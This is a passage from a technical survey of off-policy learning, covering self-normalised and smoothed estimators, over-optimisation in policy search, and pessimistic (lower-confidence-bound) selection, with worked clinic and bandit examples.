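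This estimate is a weighted average of logged rewards, so it always lies within their range, and adding $c$ to every reward adds exactly $c$ to every estimate. Its small bias vanishes as the log grows.

When Swaminathan and Joachims shifted all the rewards in the TMC data below zero, their earlier method learned a policy that got 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong, which is worse than random guessing. The average weight was 0.000, so the policy gave the logged actions almost no probability. With the rewards shifted above zero, the average weight was 2.8 and the policy got 2.15 labels wrong. The self-normalised version got about 2.07 wrong with either shift.

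Lucky records can still mislead the search when the estimate is self-normalised. If the doctors' probabilities do not depend on the patient, the self-normalised estimate for a policy that gives everyone the same treatment is that treatment's average reward in the logs. The rare treatment with one success would score 1.0 instead of 2.0, which is still above the standard treatment's 0.6. Swaminathan and Joachims found that the variance penalty was still needed. Without it, the self-normalised method got 3.61 labels wrong on TMC, slightly more than the logging policy.

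*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes self-normalisation as a standard tool, partly because it has no parameter to tune, but argues for an additive correction instead. This correction subtracts a multiple of $\bar w(\pi) - 1$ from the original estimate, which also reduces the error from uneven weights.

### Flexible models and action-stability

A search over policies is much less reliable when the policy is a large neural network, because the network can fit every record separately. Each record contributes $r_i\, \pi(a_i \mid x_i) / \mu(a_i \mid x_i)$ to the inverse-propensity estimate. If the reward is positive, however small, this contribution is largest when the policy takes the logged action with certainty.

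Suppose a patient would get a reward of 0.3 from treatment A and 0.8 from treatment B. A fully flexible policy learns to give this patient whichever treatment the doctor's coin toss chose, even though B is the right treatment regardless of the toss.

*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) defines a property that rules this out. An objective is action-stable at a record if a single prediction would be optimal whichever action the logging policy had taken. The squared error of predicted rewards is action-stable because, if the rewards are 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B, predicting those values gives no error whichever treatment the log contains. The inverse-propensity objective is action-stable only if exactly one action has a positive reward.

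Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the rewards would make the objective stable for this patient, because A would then score −0.2 and B would score 0.3. But the baseline must lie between the best and the second-best reward for every patient. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that finding such a baseline is generally as hard as learning all the rewards.

Collecting more data may not remove the error. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider two actions with rewards of 1 and $1 + \Delta$ in every situation, each logged half the time, and a policy that copies the action of the most similar record. This policy takes the worse action half the time, so its regret is $\Delta/2$ however long the log is. Its estimated value also stays at about twice its true value. This is still regressional Goodhart, because more records would correct the estimate for any fixed policy. But a longer log also contains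 more random action choices for a flexible search to fit, much as new lucky arms kept appearing in the bandit with $N^3$ arms.

Their first experiments simulated situations described by ten numbers, with two possible actions, and trained a network with 512 hidden units on 100 records. They kept the situations and rewards fixed, redrew the logged actions 20 times and trained a new policy each time. The policies learned from reweighted rewards differed greatly, while those learned from predicted rewards hardly changed. Over 50 fresh datasets, they compared each method with one given the rewards of both actions. Having only one action's reward substantially reduced the reward earned with reweighting but had essentially no effect with prediction.

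They also used CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten categories, with a reward of 1 for the correct category and 0 otherwise. The objective is action-stable with a baseline of 0.1, which gives effective rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, but not with a baseline of −0.1, which gives 1.1 and 0.1. This small shift caused a large loss of reward. Most earlier tests of these methods had also used classification data with rewards of 0 and 1, where any baseline between 0 and 1 is stable, so the problem could easily go unnoticed.

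These results favour reward models, but under helpful conditions. The logging policy gave every action a known positive probability, and the networks could represent the true rewards. Brandfonbrener and colleagues accept that reweighting may do better when some actions never appear in the log or the model is too simple.

The doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches. It starts from a model's prediction and reweights only the difference between each logged reward and its prediction. If the model predicts 0.5 for the rare treatment, the single success gives

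$$0.5 + \frac{100 \times (1 - 0.5)}{50} = 1.5 ,$$

which is still impossible but closer to the truth than 2.0. If a flexible model has already fitted the same log exactly, every difference is 0, and the method reduces to trusting the model.

### Tuning on held-out records

One precaution is to train policies on one part of the log and compare them on another. Swaminathan and Joachims chose their settings this way, using an unbiased estimate on the held-out records. This works well when comparing a few candidates, but a long search can exploit errors in the held-out estimates too.

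Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, simulated a problem with ten actions, 1,000 training records and 1,000 validation records. TPE, an automatic tuning method, tried 1,000 combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the type of reward model and how strongly the policy favours the action with the highest prediction. TPE then kept the policy with the highest inverse-propensity estimate on the validation records. Saito and Nomura repeated this 25 times for each of three logging policies.

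| Logging policy | Estimated value during tuning | True value of the policy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | Rose | Well above the logging policy |
| Moderately good | Rose | Hardly changed |
| Nearly optimal | Rose | Fell well below the logging policy |

The search started from the logging policy, so in the last case the clinic would have done better to keep that policy. The clinic could not have learned this from the data, because the estimates showed a large improvement.

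Unlike random search, TPE uses the results of earlier trials to choose promising settings. TPE reached higher estimates than random search but found worse policies when the logging policy was nearly optimal, which is direct evidence of over-optimisation. Saito and Nomura attribute this to the heavy upper tail of the errors, since TPE sampled more settings with very large overestimates.

Their remedy replaces the estimate with a lower bound and mixes each candidate policy with the logging policy. The logging policy's share increases if it keeps beating the candidates. With the nearly optimal logging policy, the lower bound improved the final result by 1.6% and the mixing by 23.6%. That case naturally favours mixing, which slowed the search when the logging policy was random.

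### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, shrink large weights gradually instead of cutting them off. For rewards between 0 and 1, their estimate is

$$\hat V_\lambda(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\lambda} \log(1 + \lambda w_i r_i) .$$

Setting $\lambda$ close to 0 gives nearly the original estimate. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a success with weight 1 counts as 0.95, one with weight 10 as 6.9, and one with weight 100 as 24. The rare treatment's estimate falls from 2.0 to 0.48. Smoothing still counts the rarer success, with weight 100, for more than the one with weight 10, whereas a cap of 10 would count them equally.

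The logarithm allows a short proof that large overestimates are unlikely. Multiplying the estimate by $\lambda n$ and taking the exponential turns the sum into a product of the terms $1 + \lambda w_i r_i$. For a policy fixed in advance, each term averages $1 + \lambda V(\pi)$, and the records are independent, so

$$E\big[e^{\lambda n \hat V_\lambda(\pi)}\big] = (1 + \lambda V(\pi))^n \le e^{\lambda n V(\pi)} .$$

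A positive quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$ (Markov's inequality). Hence, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\hat V_\lambda(\pi) \le V(\pi) + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda n} .$$

This margin is the same for every policy, however rarely its actions appear in the log. If $m$ candidates are fixed before anyone looks at the records, replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/m$ makes the bound hold for all of them at once. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 records and $\lambda = 0.1$, there is at least a 95% chance that no estimate is too high by more than 0.10.

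Since the margin is equal for all candidates, the clinic can choose the highest smoothed estimate without a separate penalty. Smoothing limits overestimates, the more harmful kind of error, for every policy, but it underestimates some policies. The resulting guarantee depends on how well the log covers the best policy, not the worst-covered one. If $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the bound on regret does too, so with a long enough log the clinic will find an excellent rare treatment that it would miss with a fixed cap.

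In one test, Sakhi and colleagues chose among four policies: the faulty one that produced the log, a nearly ideal one, and two learned from the log. Over 110 runs on 11 datasets, they sometimes chose a policy worse than the logging policy when they used the original or the self-normalised estimate. They never did so with the smoothed estimate, and they chose the best policy about as often with it as with the self-normalised one.

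*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) points out that the guarantee for learning a policy from a large class includes a term that does not fall to zero even when the logging policy is already optimal. The original method also cannot retrain on all past data when a new batch of records arrives.

### Does estimation or optimisation matter more?

Aouali and Sakhi, who co-wrote the smoothing paper, later questioned whether better estimates are the right goal when there are very many actions. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2026) argues that the search then often fails to find a policy with a high estimate.

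Policies for large problems usually give each action a score $s_a$ and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes $\pi(a)$ proportional to $e^{s_a}$. Training adjusts the scores in small steps that follow the slope of the objective. The inverse-propensity estimate is linear in the probabilities, and the slope of a probability with respect to its own score is

$$\pi(a)\,(1 - \pi(a)) .$$

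When a million actions are equally likely, each has a probability of one in a million, so a good action's score barely moves at first. Aouali and Sakhi prove that, in some problems, the search stays in a poor region for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions. The number of local maxima, where small adjustments no longer help, can also grow exponentially with the number of actions.

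They recommend maximising a weighted sum of $\log \pi(a_i \mid x_i)$ instead, giving larger weights to records with higher rewards. The slope of $\log \pi(a)$ is $1 - \pi(a)$, which is close to 1 for an unlikely action. If the scores are linear in the model's parameters, every local maximum of this objective is a global maximum.

Aouali and Sakhi compared the two approaches on three recommendation datasets, with 60,000, 200,000 and one million actions. Methods based on reweighted value estimates were so sensitive to training settings, such as how many records each step used, that small changes could make their performance collapse. Training with the logarithmic objectives was stable and produced better policies on all three datasets. However, these objectives were so inaccurate as estimates of a policy's value that Aouali and Sakhi left them off the chart of estimation errors.

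Aouali and Sakhi compare two existing methods, OffCEM and POTEC, to isolate the effect of optimisation. With unlimited data, both methods have the same best policy, but OffCEM adjusts a probability for every action, while POTEC adjusts one for each of only 2,000 groups of actions. POTEC did consistently better. This may also be because a search over 2,000 groups has fewer ways to fit noise in a finite log, so Aouali and Sakhi go too far in attributing the improvement entirely to easier optimisation.

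The logarithmic objectives may also perform well partly because they keep the policy fairly close to the logged behaviour. When the weight is the reward, the policy that maximises the objective with unlimited data chooses each action in proportion to $\mu(a \mid x)\, r(x,a)$. If doctors chose A 80% of the time and B 20%, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.9, the learned policy would still give A to 69% of patients. Good results from these objectives therefore do not show that estimation errors are harmless.

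The evidence for optimisation problems is nevertheless strong when the number of actions is very large. A search over a million actions may stall long before it can exploit the errors in the estimate, and a stronger optimiser could then find a better policy. Such problems cannot explain Saito and Nomura's results, which involved only ten actions. Their search succeeded in raising the estimate, and the stronger optimiser found a worse policy. Aouali and Sakhi also accept that their objectives are unsuitable for choosing among finished policies, which still requires accurate estimates of value.

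## Ranking actions by a lower confidence bound

The lower confidence bound (LCB) algorithm subtracts a margin from each action's estimated reward and chooses the action with the highest result. The margin shrinks as the number of records of that action grows. The algorithm requires a known range for the true rewards but, unlike Bayesian shrinkage, does not require a prior for them.

### The algorithm

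Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a version for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $K$ be the number of actions and $\delta$ the permitted chance of error. The steps are:

1. For each action $a$, count its records $n_a$ and compute its average reward $\hat r_a$.
2. Compute the margin
$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2 n_a}} .$$
3. Choose the action with the highest score $\hat r_a - b_a$.

An action with no records gets an estimate of 0 and a margin of 1.

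The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent rewards lie between 0 and 1, their average differs from the true mean by more than $b$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nb^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta/K$ and solving for $b$ gives the formula. Each of the $K$ margins then fails with probability at most $\delta/K$, so they all hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$. When they all hold, the winning action's margin holds whichever action wins, which protects the decision-maker from the optimizer's curse.

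For the clinic with three treatments, $\delta = 0.01$ gives these scores:

| Treatment | Patients | Estimate | Margin | Score | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.60 | 0.126 | 0.474 | 0.60 |
| B | 40 | 0.55 | 0.283 | 0.267 | 0.55 |
| C | 4 | 0.75 | 0.894 | −0.144 | 0.45 |

The clinic now chooses A, the best treatment. The choice does not depend much on $\delta$. C would come first only if the clinic shrank all the margins to less than about a fifth of their size.

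In the 1,000-arm problem, where greedy selection almost always picks a very poor arm, $\log(2K/\delta)$ is about 12.2. The good arm has 10,000 records and a margin of 0.025, so its score is about 0.965. An arm seen once has a margin of 2.47, so even with an observed reward of 1 its score is about −1.47, and the algorithm picks the good arm.

A lower bound of −1.47 is uninformative when the reward cannot be negative. Even if every recorded reward were 1, an arm in this problem would need at least seven records to score above 0 and more than 5,000 to score above the good arm. The margins are wide because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable rewards possible and because all 1,000 margins must hold simultaneously.

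Ranking by a lower confidence bound can reject a better treatment because it has too few records. Suppose treatment C's true and estimated success rates are both 0.65. The clinic would need about 100 patients on record for C before its score exceeded A's. If the log is fixed at four patients, the clinic will never adopt C, even though it is the better treatment.

A separate margin for each action also rules out extrapolation, because an action without records scores −1. In the dose example, a clinic that scored each dose only from records of that dose would never have chosen dose 10. The algorithm would therefore have prevented a case of extremal Goodhart as well as the regressional ones. Margins computed from the fitted straight line did not prevent that choice.

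### The regret guarantee

Suppose all the margins hold. Let $\hat a$ be the action the algorithm chooses and $a^*$ the best action. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
r_{a^*} - r_{\hat a} &\le r_{a^*} - (\hat r_{\hat a} - b_{\hat a}) \\
&\le r_{a^*} - (\hat r_{a^*} - b_{a^*}) \\
&\le 2 b_{a^*} .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the chosen action's true reward is at least its lower bound. The second holds because the chosen action maximises the lower bound. The third holds because the best action's estimate is at most $b_{a^*}$ below its true reward. Xiao and colleagues call this a folklore result and could not trace it to an original paper.

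The guarantee no longer includes the margins of the other actions. If the best action has plenty of records, a thousand actions with few records do no harm apart from the small effect of $K$ on the logarithm. In the earlier bandit, where every extra poor arm made greedy selection worse, LCB chooses the good arm if that arm has 100 records, whether there is one poor arm or a million.

This also follows from the general regret bound for any proxy, which is the sum of how much the proxy underestimates one good action and the most it overestimates any action. A proxy that is a valid lower bound never overestimates an action, so the second term is at most zero.

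The guarantee can be useful even when the best action has few records, provided that a nearly equal action has many. The same three-line argument holds for any comparison action $a$, so the regret is at most the smallest value of $(r_{a^*} - r_a) + 2b_a$. Suppose again that C's true rate is 0.65. Comparing with C itself gives a bound of 1.79, which guarantees nothing. Comparing with A gives $0.05 + 2 \times 0.126$, or about 0.30. Jiang and Xie describe this as the general advantage of pessimism: the chosen policy can compete with any policy that the log covers well, even if the log hardly covers the best one.

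To express the guarantee in terms of the whole log, let $N$ be its size, and suppose the logging policy chooses the best action with probability at least $1/C^*$. On average, the log then holds at least $N/C^*$ records of that action. If $N \ge 8C^* \log(1/\delta)$, the chance of getting fewer than half that many is at most $\delta$. Putting $n = N/(2C^*)$ into twice the margin gives

$$r_{a^*} - r_{\hat a} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{C^* \log(2K/\delta)}{N}}$$

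with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. With ten actions, $C^* = 2$, 10,000 records and $\delta = 0.01$, the regret is at most 0.078. With 1,000 actions instead of ten, the limit rises only to 0.099. If the best action's share of the log falls to an eighth ($C^* = 8$), the limit for ten actions doubles to 0.156.

Rashidinejad and colleagues set $\delta = 1/N$ and bound the average regret by a multiple of $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no rule can improve on this rate in the worst case when $C^* \ge 2$. When $C^*$ is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the log on average, and choosing the most frequent action does much better. The LCB algorithm approaches that rule as the margins grow, and greedy selection as they shrink to zero. No single setting of $\delta$ gives the best rate on both sides of $C^* = 2$.

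With several situations, the regret of LCB is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^* - 1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N} ,$$

again ignoring logarithms, where $S \ge 2$ is the number of situations. This rate is the best possible for every value of $C^*$. The term $S/N$ covers situations in which the log never shows the best action. If the log comes from an expert who always acts correctly, $C^* = 1$ and only that term remains.

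The majority rule loses its advantage here because a low $C^*$ no longer means the best action is the most common one in every situation. Suppose 90% of patients are adults, 10% are children, and $C^* = 1.5$. The log need only contain the best treatment for adults in 60% of its records and the best treatment for children in 6.7%. The remaining third of the records could all be for children who received the wrong treatment, which would make it five times as common among children as the best one.

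The proof for several situations uses a margin of $\sqrt{2000 \log(2SK/\delta)/n}$, and its constants are far too large for practical use. With ten types of patient, three treatments and $\delta = 0.01$, each pairing of type and treatment would need about 17,400 records to bring its margin below 1. The Hoeffding margin for the same 30 pairings falls below 1 after five records and is about 0.21 after 100. The theorem supports the form of the rule, but a clinic would have to set the size of the margin another way.

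### A test in recommender systems

Recommender systems produce very uneven logs because they collect data only on the items they choose to show. Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, extend a 2021 conference paper that tested pessimism on this problem. They predict how likely a user is to click on each item with ridge regression, a linear regression that pulls its coefficients towards zero. Under a Bayesian interpretation, ridge regression has simple formulas for the posterior mean and variance of each prediction. The pessimistic rule ranks items by a lower bound computed from these.

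Suppose, for simplicity, that the model has one coefficient for each item and ignores differences between users. With a ridge penalty of 1, an item shown $n$ times has a posterior mean equal to its number of clicks divided by $n + 1$. Its posterior standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $\sigma$ is about 0.14 for a click rate of 2%.

| Item | Times shown | Clicks | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations |
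|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10,000 | 200 | 0.020 | 0.0014 | 0.017 |
| Rare | 20 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.0306 | −0.014 |

Greedy selection recommends the rare item because of one click, while the pessimistic rule recommends the familiar one. The ridge penalty hardly helps by itself, because it corresponds to a prior in which click rates commonly reach 10% or more. If click rates actually vary around 1.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5%, an accurate prior would lower the rare item's posterior mean to about 0.016. Greedy selection would then also recommend the familiar item, so pessimism can compensate for a poor prior.

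Jeunen and Goethals compared the rules in a wide range of simulated environments. Unlike a real log, a simulation can show what would have happened after any recommendation. One example of such a simulator is RecoGym, which Jeunen and Goethals (2020) had described earlier. It generates users who click or do not click on each recommendation, and scores a method by its click-through rate in a simulated A/B test.

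Pessimistic ranking did significantly and consistently better than ranking by the plain estimate or by the most probable value under the prior. The gains were largest when the logging policy had little randomness, the log was short and there were many items to choose from. This fits the theory, because these conditions produce many actions with few records each.

This result need not contradict the earlier finding that greedy selection among posterior means beats pessimism, because that finding came from problems drawn from the same prior that the method used. A general-purpose ridge penalty is unlikely to match the true spread of click rates, so a further margin may help. The experiments are good evidence for pessimism when the prior is rough, but they do not show that a margin would improve on a well-fitted prior. Simulated users may also differ from real ones in ways that affect both the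 greedy and pessimistic rules.

### When greedy or optimistic rules do better

The finding of Xiao and colleagues that greedy selection is nearly optimal in the worst case, for fixed numbers of records, also covers pessimistic and optimistic rules. All of these rules choose the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat r_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}} .$$

A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives greedy selection, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule that chooses by an upper confidence bound (UCB). The result holds for $\alpha$ between $-\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$ and $+\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$, where $k$ is the number of arms and $\delta$ is suitably chosen.

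It may seem strange that optimism could be reasonable when no further trials will follow. A mirror image of the LCB proof explains why. If the margins hold and $\tilde a$ is the arm with the highest upper bound, then

$$r_{a^*} \le \hat r_{a^*} + b_{a^*} \le \hat r_{\tilde a} + b_{\tilde a} \le r_{\tilde a} + 2b_{\tilde a} .$$

The regret of the optimistic rule is therefore at most twice the margin of the arm it chooses, and that of the pessimistic rule is at most twice the margin of the best arm. If every arm has many records, both bounds are small. When some arms have far fewer records than others, the optimistic rule tends to choose an arm with a large margin, so its bound is large.

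This guarantee improves online, as each trial shrinks the chosen arm's margin. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) study a learner that starts with a log and then continues online. They find that LCB suits short deployments because it can compete with any policy that the log covers well. A clinic that must commit permanently to one protocol is an extreme case of a short deployment.

An example with two arms shows how much the rules can differ. Let the rewards have normal noise of variance 1, and let one arm have 100 records and the other ten. One arm is better by 0.3. With two arms and $\delta = 0.05$, the full margin is $2.72/\sqrt{n}$, and the average regrets are:

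| Better arm | Greedy | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with 100 records | 0.055 | 0.001 | 0.242 |
| The one with 10 records | 0.055 | 0.242 | 0.001 |

If each arm is equally likely to be the better one, greedy selection has the lowest average regret. Pessimism has lower average regret than greedy selection only if the arm with more records is the better one at least 78% of the time. Halving the margin lowers this threshold to about 68%. Whether to use a margin, and how large to make it, therefore depends on how often the arm with more records is the better one.

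A common goal in online theory is a rule that performs nearly as well on each bandit as any reasonable rule could. Xiao and colleagues prove that no such rule exists for a fixed log. Their proof uses pairs of bandits like those in the two rows above. A rule that favours one arm does extremely well on one bandit of the pair and badly on the other, and no rule can match the better result on both. When the log grows to 1,000 and 100 records, the pessimistic rule's higher regret in the table falls from 0.242 to 0.041, but the ratio between its higher and lower regrets grows from about 200 to about 75,000.

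With more arms, the outcome depends on which of them have many records. With the arms again numbered from best to worst and $\Delta_i$ the regret of choosing arm $i$, Xiao and colleagues bound the average regret of LCB by

$$\min_i \left( \Delta_i + \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_i}} \right) + \delta$$

and that of UCB by

$$\min_i \left( \Delta_i + \max_{j>i} \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_j}} \right) + \delta .$$

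LCB needs one good arm with many records. UCB needs a good arm for which every worse arm has many records, so that no poor arm keeps a high upper bound. According to its own bound, greedy selection needs the same good arm to meet both conditions, so it is safe only when LCB and UCB are both safe.

### The 100-arm simulations

Xiao and colleagues checked these predictions on bandits with 100 arms. The arms' true rewards fell from 1 in steps of about 0.01, with normal noise of variance 1, and they averaged the results over 500 runs.

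| How the log was divided | Best rule |
|---|---|
| 30% to the best arm, the rest spread evenly | LCB |
| 30% to the tenth-best arm, the rest spread evenly | LCB |
| 0.01% to the best arm, the rest spread evenly | UCB |
| 0.01% to each of the ten best arms, the rest spread evenly | UCB |

LCB has an advantage in the first design because the best arm has the most records and therefore the smallest margin. With 1,000 records in total, the best arm has 300 and each other arm has about seven, so at $\delta = 0.05$ their margins are 0.23 and 1.47. For LCB to choose another arm, that arm's estimate would have to be more than three standard errors above its true reward, even if its true reward were almost as high as the best arm's. UCB adds the margins instead of subtracting them, so it nearly always chooses an arm with about seven records. In the second design, LCB usually chooses the tenth-best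 arm and loses 0.09, but the other rules do worse.

In the third and fourth designs, a log of 10,000 records contains only one record of each neglected arm. UCB gives those arms a bonus of 3.9, against about 0.4 for the rest, so it chooses one of them almost regardless of their recorded rewards. This happens to be right, because the neglected arms are the best. When there are ten of them, UCB loses about 0.045 on average, while LCB chooses none of them and must lose at least 0.10.

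For UCB to win, the logging policy has to neglect good arms while recording all the bad ones thoroughly. Xiao and colleagues argue that this is rarer than the conditions that favour LCB. Suppose the log has unlimited records of $m$ arms chosen at random from $k$, and one record of each other arm. The regret bound for LCB is then lower than the bound for UCB with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!} .$$

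The exception is when the $m$ recorded arms are the $m$ worst. With ten arms, five of them well recorded, this happens once in 252 draws.

Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that one rule has lower regret than another, so Xiao and colleagues also simulated such logs. They spread the true rewards roughly evenly between 1/4 and 3/4 and randomly chose which half or quarter of the arms were well recorded. With two arms, LCB and UCB each did best half of the time. As the number of arms grew, the share of bandits on which LCB did best quickly approached 1.

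This happened even though the well-recorded arms were no better on average than the others. If 50 of 100 arms are well recorded, the best of those 50 is typically about the second-best arm overall, so ignoring the other 50 loses very little reward. If the other 50 have one record each, the highest of those single records will nearly always be the highest estimate overall. But the noise is much larger than the differences between the arms, so the true reward of the arm with that record averages only about 0.55. Many rarely recorded arms are therefore enough to make pessimism useful, provided that a fair number of arms have long records.

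### Why the optimality results differ

Rashidinejad and colleagues find that ranking actions by a lower confidence bound is much better than greedy selection in the worst case, while Xiao and colleagues find that the two are nearly equal. Both results are correct, because the two papers take the worst case over different sets of bandits.

The 1,000-arm log holds 10,999 records, of which 10,000 belong to the first arm. If that arm is the best, $C^*$ is 1.1 and $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ is 0.01. The exact guarantee for LCB is then a regret of at most 0.05, which is twice the first arm's margin. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only bandits in which the log covers the best action to a stated degree, which here excludes any bandit in which one of the other 999 arms is best.

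Xiao and colleagues keep the counts but allow any arm to be the best. Suppose the first arm has a true reward of 0.5, one unknown arm among the other 999 returns 1 with probability 0.99, and the rest return 1 with probability 0.01. The good arm and about ten poor ones will have returned 1 on their only trial, and the log gives no way to tell them apart. The best available choice is almost always the first arm, with a regret of 0.49. Every rule does badly on bandits like this, so comparing rules by their worst-case regret hardly distinguishes them.

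Their upper bound on the worst-case regret is $12\sqrt{\log(k/\delta)/n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records for the arm with the fewest. For 100 arms with rewards between 0 and 1, this bound exceeds 1, the largest possible regret, until every arm has nearly 800 records. The near-equality of the rules therefore gives only weak support for greedy selection when some arms have few records, but it does refute the claim that pessimism is optimal whatever the log contains.

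Anyone who accepts the assumption of Rashidinejad and colleagues has a clear reason to use LCB. The assumption is plausible for a clinic whose doctors have tried hard to find the best treatment. The doctors cannot confirm it from the log, however, because an untested treatment might be better. Without the assumption, LCB will still do nearly as well as the best of the actions with long records, though perhaps not as well as the best action overall.

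Xiao and colleagues justify pessimism in another way, by judging regret relative to the difficulty of the problem. They define a bandit's difficulty as the average error a good estimator would make in predicting the best arm's reward if the best arm were known. The regret of LCB exceeds this difficulty by at most a factor that grows like $\sqrt{\log N}$, while greedy selection and UCB have no such limit.

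Suppose the better of two arms has 10,000 records, the other has one, the noise has variance 1 and the true rewards differ by 0.5. The difficulty, measured as the average error in predicting the better arm's reward from its records, is about 0.008. Greedy selection chooses the wrong arm 31% of the time, so its average regret is 0.154, about 19 times the difficulty. With a million records of the better arm, greedy selection has about the same regret, but the difficulty is so much smaller that the ratio exceeds 190. LCB uses the long record and almost never chooses the wrong arm.

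Under this criterion, large regret counts for less when the best arm has few records, which is where LCB performs badly. Xiao and colleagues therefore present it as a description of what pessimism achieves, not as proof that everyone should be pessimistic. The mirror-image proof suggests that defining difficulty as the largest error in predicting any of the other arms would favour optimism. The weighting therefore restores the case for pessimism mainly for people who already want a rule that exploits good evidence about the best action.

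### Guaranteed reward and worst-case regret

LCB maximises the worst-case reward, but Xiao and colleagues judge it by regret. When the true rewards are known, maximising reward is the same as minimising regret, because the two add up to a constant. Jiang and Xie point out that these goals can lead to different choices when the decision-maker prepares for the worst case.

Suppose a clinic estimates from its data that an established drug's success rate is between 0.5 and 0.7, and a new drug's is between 0.3 and 1.0.

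| Choice | Lowest possible success rate | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Established drug | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New drug | 0.3 | 0.4 |

LCB chooses the established drug because its success rate is at least 0.5. The regret from this choice is largest, at $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, if the established drug works half of the time and the new one would always have worked. A clinic that wants to limit its worst-case regret should choose the new drug, whose regret cannot exceed $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

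Choosing at random can reduce the worst-case regret further. If the clinic gives each patient the new drug with probability 5/9, its average regret cannot exceed 0.22, whichever drug is better. Jiang and Xie give an example in which two actions have the same worst-case regret and choosing between them with equal probability halves it. Randomising does not raise the guaranteed reward in the table, which is highest when every patient receives the established drug.

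With two actions and margins of equal size above and below each estimate, the action with the lower worst-case regret is simply the one with the higher estimate. For actions 1 and 2 with lower bounds $L$ and upper bounds $U$, action 1 is at least as safe as action 2 if

$$U_2 - L_1 \le U_1 - L_2 ,$$

which rearranges to $L_2 + U_2 \le L_1 + U_1$. The sum of an action's bounds is twice its estimate. Greedy selection therefore minimises worst-case regret among choices without randomisation, which helps to explain why it fares well in Xiao and colleagues' analysis.

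This changes when many actions have few records. An action's worst-case regret is the highest upper bound among the other actions minus its own lower bound. If two or more actions share the highest upper bound, that bound is the same for every choice, so the action with the highest lower bound also has the smallest worst-case regret. In the 1,000-arm problem, a single record cannot rule out a true reward of almost 1 for any rare arm, so LCB both maximises worst-case reward and minimises worst-case regret. The choice between these two goals matters most when the decision-maker is comparing a few serious candidates.

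Jiang and Xie conclude that people should choose the measure that reflects their preferences and analyse each rule by the measure it optimises. A clinic that must meet a minimum success rate has good reason to maximise guaranteed reward, while an investor who must explain missed opportunities may care more about regret.

### When every answer has the same lower bound

Pessimism can also fail to distinguish between the available choices. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) constructs such a case, in which a language model generates several candidate answers and must return a good one. Each answer has reward 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. The learner has a log of prompts and labelled answers, and knows a set of reward functions that contains the true one.

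The pessimistic method keeps every reward function that fits the log and rates at least one of the current candidates as good. It then gives each candidate the lowest reward that any of these functions assigns to it. The labels are exact, so the method includes no margin for noise, and all the uncertainty is about prompts that aren't in the log.

Pessimism works well in one of their examples. The possible answers to each prompt have a fixed order, and they are good up to some unknown point and bad after it. If any candidate is good, the earliest one in the order must be. Pessimism gives that candidate a reward of 1 and finds the right answer without knowing where the good answers end.

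In the example where pessimism fails, each prompt has two answers, X and Y. For every prompt except one, X is good and Y may be good or bad. X and Y swap roles for the remaining prompt, and the learner does not know which prompt that is.

Suppose a new prompt is not in the log, both answers are among the candidates, and the log does not show which prompt is the exception. X might be bad because the new prompt could be the exception, and Y might be bad because it could be an ordinary prompt. The lowest plausible reward is therefore 0 for both answers, so a pessimistic ranking does not favour either. X is still the sensible choice because it is good for every prompt but one.

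Taking the minimum discards this information, because a single reward function that makes X bad counts as much as all the functions that make it good. The ordinary LCB algorithm can lose information similarly if the decision-maker raises every negative score to 0. With ten treatments, four patients on each and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is 0.97, so all treatments that failed even once would tie at 0. If the decision-maker leaves the scores negative, LCB ranks the treatments in the same order as their estimates, because all the margins are equal.

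Hanneke and colleagues replace the minimum with a tournament. The learner uses the log to train a comparator, which predicts which answer is good in any pair that contains one good and one bad answer. For a new prompt, the learner compares all pairs of candidates and returns the candidate with the most wins. If the comparator is right about every pair with one good and one bad candidate, and $B$ of the candidates are bad, each good candidate beats all $B$ bad ones. A bad candidate loses to every good one and can beat at most the other $B - 1$ bad ones, so the winner must be good.

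In the example with X and Y, the comparator can learn from ordinary prompts to prefer X. It will be wrong about the exceptional prompt if that prompt is missing from the log. A long enough log will probably contain the exception unless it is rare, in which case the mistake will seldom matter. The tournament therefore allows a small average error, whereas the pessimistic method requires an answer that is good under every remaining possibility.

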